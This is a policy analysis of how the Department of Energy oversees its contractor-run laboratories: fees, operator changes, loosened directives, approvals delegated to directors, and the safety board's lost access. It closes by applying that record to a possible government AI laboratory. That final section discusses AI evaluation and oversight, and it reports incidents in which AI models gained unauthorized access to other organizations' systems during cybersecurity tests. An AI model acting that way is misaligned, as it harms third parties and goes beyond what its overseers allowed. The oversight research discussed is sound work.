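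The new operator had a strong incentive to perform well, because it could earn up to 13 more years on its seven-year contract. DOE had first tried these extensions, called award terms, at Sandia in fiscal year 2004. GAO recommended in 2005 that DOE evaluate that trial before using award terms elsewhere, but DOE did not wait. According to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019), the operator then failed to meet safety requirements in every fiscal year from 2012 to 2015. It suspended work at a nuclear facility from June 2013 to September 2016 to correct safety problems.

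In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository in New Mexico, and released radioactive material. Workers had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture reacted. The accident helped close the repository for nearly three years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

NNSA withheld about 90 percent of the operator's fee for that fiscal year. The commission put the available fee at $63.4 million, so the penalty was roughly $57 million. This was far more than Triad lost in 2025, but a fraction of the cost of the accident, most of which the government paid. The operator also failed to earn further years on its contract, which ended in 2018 but could have run until 2026.

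Despite these penalties, the operator fell short on safety again in fiscal year 2015. It may have needed more time, since a nuclear facility cannot retrain staff and rewrite procedures in a few months. But both incentives had been in place for years before the drum burst and had not prevented the accident.

NNSA asked for new proposals in October 2017, received four, and chose Triad in June 2018. Triad took over that November. Its members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit that helps run several other laboratories. The University of California has been part of every operator Los Alamos has had.

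The new contract had a smaller fee, a shorter term and a clause requiring the operator to improve the safety culture. NNSA put the cost of the competition at about $14.8 million and expected the smaller fee to save $76.1 million over ten years. The expected saving is about five times the cost of the competition, but only about 0.3 percent of what the laboratory would spend over those ten years at the rate NNSA estimated in 2018.

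The savings were small partly because bidders for these contracts compete over very little of the cost. According to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024), NNSA estimated the total value of four such contracts from its own budget forecasts, and bidders used that estimate to calculate their proposed fees. A bidder that could run the laboratory for 10 percent less had no simple way to offer a lower total price.

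It is harder to say whether the change made Los Alamos safer. NNSA officials told GAO that safety was a main reason for the competition, but their report to Congress on the competition's costs and benefits did not describe the safety improvement they expected. A later GAO review found that Triad had made the laboratory somewhat safer and that NNSA still wanted further improvement, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA*. In 2025, seven years after Triad took over, NNSA was still criticizing it for poor planning of hazardous work and repeated breaches of procedure in the plutonium building.

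These problems may have persisted partly because most of the staff stay when an operator changes. NNSA counted a stable workforce as one of the benefits of the Los Alamos competition and reported that the change had not disrupted the laboratory's work. But staff who stay also keep their habits, and many of the faults NNSA found in 2025 concerned how workers and their supervisors did everyday tasks.

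### What happened to the Y-12 contract

Y-12 also got a new operator after the 2012 break-in, but NNSA was already running a competition for a single contract to cover both Y-12 and Pantex when the break-in happened. The winner, Consolidated Nuclear Security, took over both plants in 2014. NNSA had wanted one contract mainly to save money. In March 2015 a senior NNSA official said the consolidation had already saved $80 million, partly through lower award fees (Jacobson, 2015, *Y-12/Pantex Mgmt. Consolidation Has Already Saved $80M, NNSA Says*). The official was responding to GAO, which had found that NNSA's report to Congress did not clearly or completely describe the expected costs and benefits.

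NNSA later reversed the merger. In November 2021 it awarded a new contract for both plants, but a competitor protested. DOE then canceled the award and decided to hold separate competitions, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*. Pantex now has its own operator, PanTeXas Deterrence.

Consolidated Nuclear Security still ran Y-12 in fiscal year 2025. Despite the overruns at the Uranium Processing Facility, the company received an overall rating of Excellent and about 92 percent of its fee that year. NNSA can grade large projects separately, so the rating may not cover the facility. Even so, an operator can evidently have one of DOE's largest overruns without promptly losing its contract.

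### How believable is the threat?

Few of DOE's operators have faced much competition. GAO counted 22 management and operating contracts in fiscal year 2015. DOE had most recently awarded or extended five of them, accounting for more than 30 percent of the spending, without competition. Another seven had attracted only one offer. The other ten, with about half of the spending, had received at least two. On average, the contracts would last 17 years if DOE used every option and the operators earned every award term.

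Federal purchasing rules encourage this stability, since an agency is supposed to replace one of these operators mainly when it expects performance or cost to improve meaningfully. DOE officials also told GAO that an operator with a long contract has more reason to invest in the site and train its staff. DOE had added award terms partly to attract more bidders, but the resulting longer contracts also give companies fewer chances to bid.

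The cost of bidding, relative to the fee, helps explain the single offers. In 2009 DOE wrote that companies regularly reported spending $3 million to $5 million on a proposal. That is a reasonable risk for a laboratory such as Los Alamos, where one year's award fee can be more than five times as much. At Fermilab, a losing bid could cost nearly the maximum the operator can earn in a year. Some incumbents have an even stronger position because they own the land. Stanford University owns the land under SLAC, and Iowa State University owns the land under Ames, so a rival would have to run the laboratory on its competitor's campus.

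Even when DOE attracts bidders, the competition can fail. In 2020, DOE canceled the award of a $10 billion cleanup contract at Hanford, although GAO had rejected a protest against it earlier that year, according to the trade magazine ENR. In its 2024 review, GAO found that DOE lacked reliable data on how many solicitations and awards it had canceled, and that cancellations had caused bidders financial losses. Companies that lose money this way have less reason to bid again. GAO also examined 20 large contracts, and the files for eight of them contained no evidence that officials had reviewed the lessons of earlier purchases.

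Competitions also take time and staff. DOE starts planning at least two years before a management and operating contract expires, and its procurement staff have heavy workloads. A 2013 study found that each NNSA procurement employee working on these contracts was responsible for about $287 million of spending, compared with a federal average of $9 million.

An operator can therefore perform poorly and still keep its contract for a while. In August 2026, NNSA used its last option to extend the Savannah River operator's contract to September 30, 2027 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*), even though the operator had earned less than half of its milestone fee the year before. NNSA had already asked for bids from possible successors but needed someone to run the site in the meantime.

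Good operators often keep their contracts without having to compete for them. UChicago Argonne, which has run Argonne since 2006, signed a new five-year contract in July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). Such an extension may reward good work, and it spares the laboratory a long period of uncertainty. NASA has never put the Jet Propulsion Laboratory up for competition, and the Defense Department has never done so for Lincoln Laboratory, so neither agency seems to think that a laboratory's operator needs the threat of replacement.

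The threat of replacement is real in some cases, however. Five companies bid to run the Nevada test site in a competition that began in 2015, and NNSA chose a new operator. At Los Alamos, Bechtel and its industrial partners lost what could have been another eight years of fees. Other operators' parent companies will have noticed, even if none of them expects to lose a contract over one bad year.

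### What officials have to know first

The fee and the contract give an operator's parents a reason to deal with problems that officials can see. If a director neglects maintenance or keeps missing deadlines, officials can document it, cut the fee and ask the parents to step in. If nothing improves, they can bring in new managers. Even in these cases, the parents' attention may matter more than the money, as it apparently did with Argonne's radiation protection program.

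Neither cutting an operator's fee nor replacing the operator helps when DOE causes the problem. DOE could not have prevented the $500 million of cost growth in its cleanup projects by cutting the contractors' fees, because it had agreed to the changes in requirements. A new operator at Los Alamos would have inherited the same budgets, production targets and old buildings.

Penalties give managers another reason to hide faults, because NNSA uses the operator's own reports when it sets the fee. NNSA tries to reduce this incentive by giving credit for a good response to an accident. That helps with accidents, which are hard to hide, but it helps less with faults that only the laboratory's own staff would notice.

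The waste drum from Los Alamos was this kind of problem until it burst. DOE's accident investigators found that NNSA had relied too much on information from the operator instead of doing its own assessments. NNSA could take away $57 million afterward without knowing any chemistry, but to prevent the accident, an official would have had to check how workers were packing the waste and recognize that the cat litter was dangerous.

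## What is gained and lost when rules are cut and operators approve their own projects?

In 2025 and 2026 DOE loosened two of its main controls over operators. It rewrote dozens of directives and canceled others, and it let some laboratory directors, whom the operators employ, approve construction projects that used to need a federal official's approval. The department expects these changes to make work faster and cheaper. Any time saved should be apparent within months, but a fault that a review would have caught can take years to appear.

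### How a construction project gets approved

An operator needs more than money from Congress to put up a building. Until August 2026, DOE Order 413.3B governed projects expected to cost more than $50 million and required federal approval at five points, called critical decisions. The table, based on GAO's July 2026 report *DOE Project Streamlining*, shows the main checks on a project of $100 million or more.

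| Critical decision | What the official approves | Main checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for the project | Independent cost review, from $750 million |
| CD-1 | The preferred option and a rough cost range | Design review; independent cost review or estimate |
| CD-2 | The baseline: scope, cost and completion date | Design review; independent cost estimate; outside review of whether the plan is achievable |
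| CD-3 | The start of construction | Final design review; new independent cost estimate |
| CD-4 | Completion or the start of operations | Project meets its completion criteria |

For an independent cost estimate, a separate team works out its own figure from the project's technical plans. Congress requires these estimates at CD-2 and CD-3 for projects above $100 million, so DOE cannot drop them by changing its order. The order also required peer reviews, in which experts from outside the project examined its progress at least once a year for most of its life.

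More expensive projects needed approval from more senior officials. The Deputy Secretary approved projects of $750 million or more, an under secretary approved those from $100 million up to $750 million, and the head of a program office approved those from $50 million up to $100 million. Each could delegate the decision.

The Office of Science had been largely exempt from the order since 2011, although its officials said they followed the order's principles. The office's record is good evidence that peer reviews help. In 2008 GAO found that frequent independent reviews had helped the office catch problems before they affected a project's cost or schedule, and the next year GAO took the office off the high-risk list.

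### The cuts before the Y-12 break-in

DOE had already made one round of cuts to its other control, its directives, from about 2009 to 2012. Lobsenz reported in the trade newsletter Defense Daily that the department wanted to remove "low-value, burdensome" safety and security rules. DOE's independent oversight office led the effort and sought to eliminate half of the directives it was mainly responsible for. The proposed changes affected rules on foreign visitors, the tracking of computer disks and other removable storage, and protection of the public from radiation.

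Later reviewers found that the effort had gone too far at some sites and had changed little at others. NNSA had replaced some of DOE's security directives with its own, which left Y-12 without a deadline for repairing critical equipment. After the 2012 break-in there, NNSA began to restore DOE's versions. DOE had removed some rules but had not fixed the process that let old ones accumulate, and in 2015 most of its orders for contractors were still overdue for review.

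### What the laboratory directors asked for

Early in 2025, DOE headquarters asked the laboratories for ideas on efficiency. According to *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs* (Zhang, 2025), all 17 directors answered in a joint letter, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright acted on it within weeks. His March 21 memorandum, *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright, 2025), raised the limit on the project authority DOE could delegate to contractor-run laboratories from $50 million to $300 million. Projects between $300 million and $1 billion that were going well would need independent reviews only at certain critical decisions. The rules for projects above $1 billion would not change.

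The directors themselves had proposed the $300 million threshold. John Wagner, who runs Idaho National Laboratory and chaired the directors' council, told Zhang that extra approvals make sense for something like a new neutron source but add little to a routine office building. He added that $50 million buys less than it once did. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, predicted that his laboratory alone would save tens of millions of dollars.

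The office building is a fair example, but cost is a crude measure of difficulty. At $213 million, the Calciner project at Y-12, which will turn recovered uranium into a dry solid for storage, falls well below the new threshold, even though its cost has almost doubled.

The memorandum also reduced DOE's control over pay. Laboratories had needed approval to change their compensation plans, but would now answer for their decisions in annual audits. The director of the Thomas Jefferson laboratory thought this could cut the time needed to hire key staff by up to 40 percent. Reviewers of transactional oversight had long recommended this kind of change. Mistakes in pay are much easier to correct than a badly designed building, because an auditor can find an improper bonus afterward and the government can refuse to reimburse it.

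Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund DOE, asked GAO to investigate. They wrote that 53 percent of the department's project portfolio, worth more than $24 billion, was missing its cost or schedule targets. The figure shows how much money is at stake if the old reviews were preventing something worse, but it does not show that the reviews worked, because those projects went wrong under them.

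### Which projects changed hands

GAO found that DOE was managing 80 projects at contractor-run sites in January 2026, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. The changes could affect 66 of them, of which 41 were estimated to cost $300 million or less and 25 between $300 million and $1 billion. The other 14 were too expensive to qualify.

By then the Office of Science had given laboratory directors the power to make critical decisions on 20 projects at nine laboratories. Those projects are estimated to cost a total of $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion, only about 4 percent of the cost of the whole portfolio. Fifteen of the projects already had approval for construction, so only the final critical decision remained. The directors have therefore had few chances to do the hardest part of the job, which is to decide whether a cost estimate is good enough to begin construction. One project they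 received, a modernization of infrastructure at Berkeley Lab, has a cost range that reaches $386 million, which is above the limit.

The Office of Science still requires projects to report their performance to DOE's central database, and it can take back approval authority if a project is badly managed or stops making progress. It kept eight eligible projects under federal approval because of staff shortages at the laboratory, poor performance, unsettled plans or nuclear hazards. The Office of Nuclear Energy handed over approval of two of its three eligible projects at Idaho.

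NNSA refused to let operators approve any of its 13 projects. Its general counsel had advised that approving a project is an inherently governmental function, which only federal officials may perform. The Office of Science evidently read the rules differently, although both belong to the same department and use the same kind of contract. NNSA chose instead to save time on reviews. In September 2025 the Deputy Secretary allowed it to combine some critical decisions and, before several of these decisions, to hold only the independent reviews that Congress requires.

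Science officials told GAO that federal approval had been duplicative because directors already reviewed the same documents before sending them on. GAO gives no figures on how often federal officials rejected or changed what they received, which would show whether the Science officials were right. GAO was concerned that with fewer reviews, cost estimates would be less reliable and officials would discover problems later. It cited the Uranium Processing Facility, where officials had noticed the overruns late.

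GAO judged it too early to say whether the changes were working, and found that DOE had set no goals or measures that would show whether they were. Office of Science officials had not estimated the savings and did not plan to. DOE agreed to fix this by September 30, 2027, by comparing streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar scope and complexity, and the Office of Science will write up the results. The comparison will probably make the new approach look better than it is, because the office kept some of its most troubled and hazardous projects under the old one.

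DOE's *Project Dashboard* (2026), which lists August ratings for active projects, rates the Material Plasma Exposure eXperiment at Oak Ridge Red, the worst grade. The $201 million project is one of the 20 that laboratory directors now control. Several others, including projects at Brookhaven and Berkeley, are Green. The Oak Ridge project was already under construction in January, so its trouble may have started before the director took over. But a Red rating is the kind of warning that is supposed to make the Office of Science consider taking a project back.

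### The new project order

DOE officials told GAO in March 2026 that the revision of Order 413.3B was on hold, partly because a senior official who helped run the directives process had left. The Deputy Secretary signed a replacement on August 5, less than three weeks after GAO published its report. DOE's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), or Order 413.3C, moves decisions down one level for projects costing $100 million to $300 million or $750 million to $1 billion.

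| Who approves | Order 413.3B | Order 413.3C |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy Secretary | $750 million or more | $1 billion or more |
| Under secretary | $100 million to $750 million | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Head of program office | $50 million to $100 million | $50 million to $300 million |

The official at any level can delegate further. Operators can receive authority over projects below $300 million and, if the risk is fairly low and they have a record of success, over more expensive ones too. DOE thus went beyond the $300 million ceiling the directors had requested. Federal officials must still approve the need for every project. The order covers the weapons sites, but if NNSA's lawyers are right about the law, it cannot make delegation legal there.

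The order requires more independent review than officials had expected. They had told GAO that the Secretary's memorandum would end the requirement for peer reviews, but the order still requires them every year for projects above $300 million. It also keeps independent cost estimates for projects of $100 million or more. The department's project management office will now check baselines only for projects of $300 million or more, up from $100 million, and the program office's own staff will check those below that threshold. For most nuclear facilities, the design must be at least 90 percent complete before anyone approves a baseline. That rule addresses one cause of past overruns, baselines built on bad early estimates.

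The order also warns that a project's owner "should never be the sole cost estimator" because of the conflict of interest. An operator that approves its own project has a similar conflict, since it wants the building, its staff prepare the estimate, and its director decides whether the estimate is sound. For projects above $100 million, an outside team still produces a second estimate, but below that there may be no independent estimate.

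### How many directives did DOE change?

The project order was part of a much larger revision that DOE called Project Velocity, which began with a memorandum of October 17, 2025. The revision covered roughly 80 orders, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). DOE released the first batch on August 13, 2026, under a new name, the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative.

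Berkeley Lab (2026) told its staff that this first phase had revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of them in its own contract. Murray and Kaptur counted 50 (46 revised and four canceled) in a November 20 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

Some of the difference may come from how merged orders are counted. In the list of directives in Fermilab's contract, 26 new or revised directives took effect on August 18 and eight disappeared. Four of the eight concerned security: sensitive unclassified information, physical protection, guard forces, and the control of nuclear material. A single new order, 470.7, which covers the whole safeguards and security program, appeared the same day and probably replaced those four. Counting the old orders that DOE merged gives a higher total than counting the documents it issued. This would explain perhaps half of the gap, and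 Berkeley Lab's figure was only approximate.

The other four removed orders have no obvious successor on the list, and they are probably the four that Murray and Kaptur counted as canceled:

- Order 231.1B, on reporting injuries and other safety and environmental data;
- Order 232.2A, on reporting "occurrences," which are accidents, near misses and other abnormal events;
- Order 252.1A, on how DOE develops technical standards;
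- Order 442.2, a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a technical decision about safety.

DOE may have moved some of these requirements into other orders. In its new order on learning from experience, DOE (2026) still tells its safety office to look for trends in occurrence reports, so the department presumably expects operators to keep writing them. Fermilab's contract also still includes the order on accident investigations and the department's employee concerns program, which staff can use. But if each operator now decides for itself what counts as an occurrence, headquarters will find it harder to compare sites, and it already struggles to compare cleanup sites.

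Some orders had been removed from Fermilab's contract earlier. Order 226.1B, DOE's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2011), which sets the requirements for contractor assurance systems, was removed in August 2025. The list shows no replacement, although another clause of the contract still covers these systems. Order 470.4B, the previous general security order, was removed in May 2025, fifteen months before Order 470.7 replaced it. More specific security orders stayed in place in the meantime, but a count of "revised" directives does not show gaps like this one.

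### One rule before and after

The order on independent oversight is a good test of what "revised" means because it governs the department's own inspectors, the Office of Enterprise Assessments. The table compares DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2015), as amended in January 2026, with *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), which the Deputy Secretary signed on August 5.

| Subject | Old order | New order |
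|---|---|---|
| Place in the department | Under the Office of Management | Reports directly to the Secretary's office |
| Work others have done | Inspectors coordinate schedules with program and field offices | No repeating an assessment from the past 12 months or one planned for the next 12 |
| Plans to correct faults | Inspectors can review any plan they choose | Inspectors can review a plan if the responsible manager asks |
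| Checking that corrections worked | Inspectors must verify a selection | No such requirement |
| Response to an imminent danger | Managers report within 10 working days to their program head and the inspectors | Managers report within 5 working days to their program head |

Some of these changes strengthen inspection. Inspectors gain a more independent position, managers must deal with dangers faster, and unannounced tests are still allowed. The limit on repeated work follows the laboratory commission's 2015 advice to make "maximum use" of local assessments.

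The new order goes further than the commission did, barring inspectors from duplicating "any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems." Those systems are supposed to cover safety, security and business functions, so read literally, the ban could apply to almost anything an inspector might want to examine. The order still requires inspectors to evaluate assurance systems and lets them pursue serious doubts about an earlier assessment. How much they can do will depend on which passage managers cite when they object to an inspection. The Deputy Secretary settles scheduling disputes that lower-level officials can't resolve.

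The loss of follow-up matters more in practice. Contractors sometimes close serious problems too early, as one did repeatedly at Hanford. Under the old order, federal inspectors had to check some of the corrections made in response to their findings. Under the new order, they must tell the program head if a finding has not been resolved properly, but they don't have to check the corrections, and the manager who approved a correction can decide not to ask them to.

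### The case for cutting

DOE's August announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), presents the changes as overdue. Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others had complained for more than thirty years that the directives were needlessly complex. The department said it was finally acting on their advice while keeping rigorous safety and security standards, and that scientists and technicians would get more time for their work.

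Much of this argument is right, because the laboratory commission did find outdated rules in 2015. GAO's work supports it less well, because GAO has reported for more than 30 years that DOE's oversight of its operators is inadequate.

The directors of the weapons laboratories argued at a conference in January 2026 that rules usually follow an accident and are then very hard to remove, even when they no longer help. They said earlier reforms had made the easiest changes, whereas this one would review the orders systematically. Where hazards were low, they wanted to use commercial standards and even analysis by AI. Wilden (2026), in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*, described the aim as faster modernization of warheads. Such an effort could cut useless paperwork, but it could also create pressure to loosen rules that slow production for a good reason.

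Mason had roughly estimated the savings from the new project rules at Los Alamos. DOE gave no estimate in its August announcement for any of the directives it revised, so the total savings are unknown. The department also failed to assess costs thoroughly when it added many of the old rules.

### What the nuclear safety board could not see

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the outside body best placed to judge the new safety orders. In 2025, as DOE began changing its workforce and rules, DNFSB told the Secretary it was confident the department could avoid harming safety, and asked for briefings twice a year. Under a 2022 agreement, DNFSB staff were supposed to comment on draft directives along with DOE's own experts.

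By March 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) could no longer say which safety standards it would review that year, because DOE had changed how it handled revisions. In its *Annual Directives Letter* (2026), the board noted the agreement and the start of Project Velocity, asked for a briefing on every revision under way, and urged DOE to keep using its comment process or a similar one.

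The same month, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, senior officials of NNSA and the cleanup office ordered field staff to withhold certain kinds of information from the board and to "disregard" any "directives" it gave. The board cannot issue directives, so that part of the order had little legal effect, but staff could easily have taken it as a reason to cooperate less.

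On July 10, DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that DOE had not shown the board large numbers of draft safety directives and regulations. The board had written to the Secretary in April asking for a solution by the end of May, and had received no answer. Less than four weeks after the report, DOE approved the new orders. Those added to Fermilab's contract included revised versions of the main orders on facility safety and quality assurance.

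The board's complaint is about access and does not prove that the new orders are weaker. With access, though, its staff might have found a dangerous omission while it was still easy to correct. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports that the board also accused DOE of breaking the 2022 agreement. The public can see less too, because the board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it and DOE work out how to screen documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* reports that a member's departure left the board still without a quorum.

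### Objections from neighbors and Congress

Tri-Valley CAREs, the watchdog group near Livermore, used the directors' argument to defend the rules. It wrote that if rules came from particular incidents, that was because the incidents were serious, and that the sites have become safer since. It noted that more than 3,100 former Livermore employees have filed claims for illnesses they blame on radiation and toxic chemicals at work. Such illnesses can reflect exposures from decades ago, so the claims are better evidence of what happened under older practices than of which current rules prevent harm. The group's complaint about secrecy was stronger, because DOE told the public almost nothing in the months before the release about which orders it was reviewing.

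The group also opposes a separate DOE proposal, "Zero-Based Regulating," under which many of the department's regulations would expire on a fixed date unless officials reviewed and renewed them. The group says these include the rules that protect contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. Expiry dates would solve the old problem of outdated rules staying in force when officials miss a review, but they could also remove useful rules for the same reason. DOE has a long record of missing its own review deadlines, and it has just lost a fifth of its staff.

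In their November letter, Murray and Kaptur asked DOE's acting inspector general, Sarah Nelson, to evaluate the whole initiative. They objected to the loss of standard injury and occurrence reporting and of formal ways to settle disputes. They want to know what safety analysis DOE did, whether the changes weaken the department's legal authority or technical capacity, and whether it will still detect overruns and worker exposures early.

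They also asked whether operators had proposed or drafted the new wording. DOE has said openly that it worked with laboratory leaders, and the $300 million threshold came from the directors. Consulting them was sensible, because they know better than officials in Washington which rules waste time. But they have less reason to point out when a rule that burdens them is useful to the government. The safety board might have done so, but it says it did not see many of the drafts.

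The letter asks for a briefing on the planned review by December 20. To judge the effect on safety, the inspector general would need comparable records of injuries and near misses from before and after August 2026. But two of the orders missing from Fermilab's contract told operators how to report such incidents.

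## How far does this record apply to a government-owned AI laboratory?

Some proposals for the US government to test or build AI models would use a contractor-run laboratory, but each adopts only part of the DOE model. Detailed plans for a government laboratory that would train the most capable models appear to be rare. DOE's experience is a good guide to the risks of relying on an operator's own reports, but a poorer guide to what the government would gain by owning an AI laboratory, because models and researchers can leave a site much more easily than a particle accelerator can.

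### Who has proposed one

The closest match is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes that the Department of Commerce sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The center would measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. It would mostly study models that others had trained. The federation compares the full-scale center to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year in funding, so it would be near the small end of the size range of DOE laboratories.

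The main argument for an FFRDC is pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers often receive at least five times the cap. An FFRDC can pay more than an agency and, the federation argues, would attract researchers who want to publish.

The federation repeats the standard division of control between "what" and "how." It cites DOE as both a success and a warning, but the warning is muddled. It says that DOE's move away from a "transactional model" led to concerns about micromanagement, whereas most reviewers of DOE thought the transactional model was itself micromanagement.

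Other proposals are vaguer about who would operate the laboratories. MITRE, a nonprofit that operates FFRDCs for Commerce and the Department of Homeland Security, has asked for investment in "federal frontier labs," according to ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Says US Government Should Invest in AI Research Grand Challenges*. MITRE would be an obvious candidate to operate one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* proposes using the existing national laboratories and giving American companies privileged tiers of partnership. The laboratories can offer such partners new data for training models, because their supercomputers can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at scales unmatched elsewhere, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

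A Vanderbilt University paper, *National Security Case for AI* (2024), goes further and calls for publicly owned and operated computing, data and model development, and for regulating private AI companies like utilities. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asked what would stop AI development from moving to countries without such regulation. That is a reasonable objection to the regulation, but it hardly applies to a public laboratory, which would stay where the government built it.

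Two other criticisms apply more directly to ownership. *Soft nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that owning advanced AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. DOE's record supports the first point, since the department owned everything at Y-12 but did not get a broken camera fixed. Ownership would also be the strongest tie between an American laboratory and the government, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that Beijing will see every such tie as evidence of containment if the United States treats advanced AI only as an asset to deny to China.

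The Genesis Mission, DOE's own AI program, follows the usual arrangement, in which the department directs and its laboratory operators do much of the work, but both also rely partly on technology from outside suppliers. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) says that the department leads the mission, in coordination with the president's assistant for science and technology. Contractor-run laboratories lead some of the projects, including a group of 32 partners, headed by Idaho National Laboratory, that will apply AI to nuclear power. Members of a consortium have provided $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing.

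### What the sponsor would own and understand

The United States has no government-owned laboratory that trains leading AI models, so how much control a sponsor would have over one can only be inferred from DOE's record and from what AI companies disclose.

DOE can replace an operator without losing the laboratory because it owns the site and most of the staff stay. An AI laboratory's essential assets would be computers, data, trained models and researchers. A contract could give the government the first three, and DOE's 2026 terms at Fermilab already address rights in models. But if the laboratory rented its computers or built on a company's model, the government would own less than it appeared to. The researchers could also find well-paid jobs at private companies, an option most accelerator physicists do not have. If a change of operator unsettled them, they might leave, and the government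 could lose much of what made the laboratory valuable.

Federal rules require the sponsor of a new FFRDC to show that it can evaluate the center's work. The federation would give oversight to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, yet it wants the FFRDC largely because federal hiring rules keep Commerce from recruiting enough AI experts. Commerce would still need some of those experts to supervise the contractor's staff. The federation's plan for frequent staff exchanges would help, much as the laboratory commission hoped job rotations would at DOE.

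Even expert officials would find the work hard to judge. A DOE inspector can compare a worker's radiation dose with a limit, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is difficult to know whether training merely taught a model to do well on the tests.

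The operator may not know the answer either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Most of DOE's troubles arose because officials did not know what the operator knew. Better reporting could have fixed that, but it would not help with a question that nobody can answer yet.

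AI models also change faster than DOE usually makes decisions. NNSA could wait months for Congress to let it move money between budget lines, and a new FFRDC takes about 18 months to set up. METR's review of the risks from automated research covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, and came out on November 5. An official who took that long to approve each step would often be deciding about a model the laboratory had already improved. DOE's slow reviews do less harm in construction, where a plant may take ten years to build.

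The operator's income matters too. Some DOE operators, such as Fermilab's, exist only to run one laboratory, so they depend heavily on the department. Others, such as Stanford University, which runs SLAC, do much other work and have less at stake. AI companies get money from customers and investors. If one of them ran a public laboratory, the government's fee would probably be a small part of its business, and it would be tempted to keep its best people and ideas for its own products. The rule that an FFRDC must be free of conflicts of interest might exclude the company anyway. A university or nonprofit would have fewer products of its own to favor but would probably know less about training the largest models.

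### How AI companies report on themselves

AI companies already produce something like the reports of a contractor assurance system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the company's assessment of the dangers from its models. On misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, the report argues for eight claims and lists the limitations of its case. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. At DOE, a contracting officer has to approve the operator's description of its assurance system, but no official has a comparable role at Anthropic.

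In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." GAO found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in the cleanup office's ratings of its contractors' systems.

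Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This is a weakness, because it put them in much the same position as the NNSA officials who judged security at Y-12 from documents the operators had written. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company.

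A separate Anthropic investigation shows how preparing for an outside check can help a company improve its internal checks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. They found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

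No DOE operator could search its employees' work this thoroughly. But the company used its own model, Claude, to look for misconduct by its models, so an outside reviewer would want to know how well Claude does this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. The company said it wanted to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026)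 reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described the two groups' terms in some detail.

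| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed subjects | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
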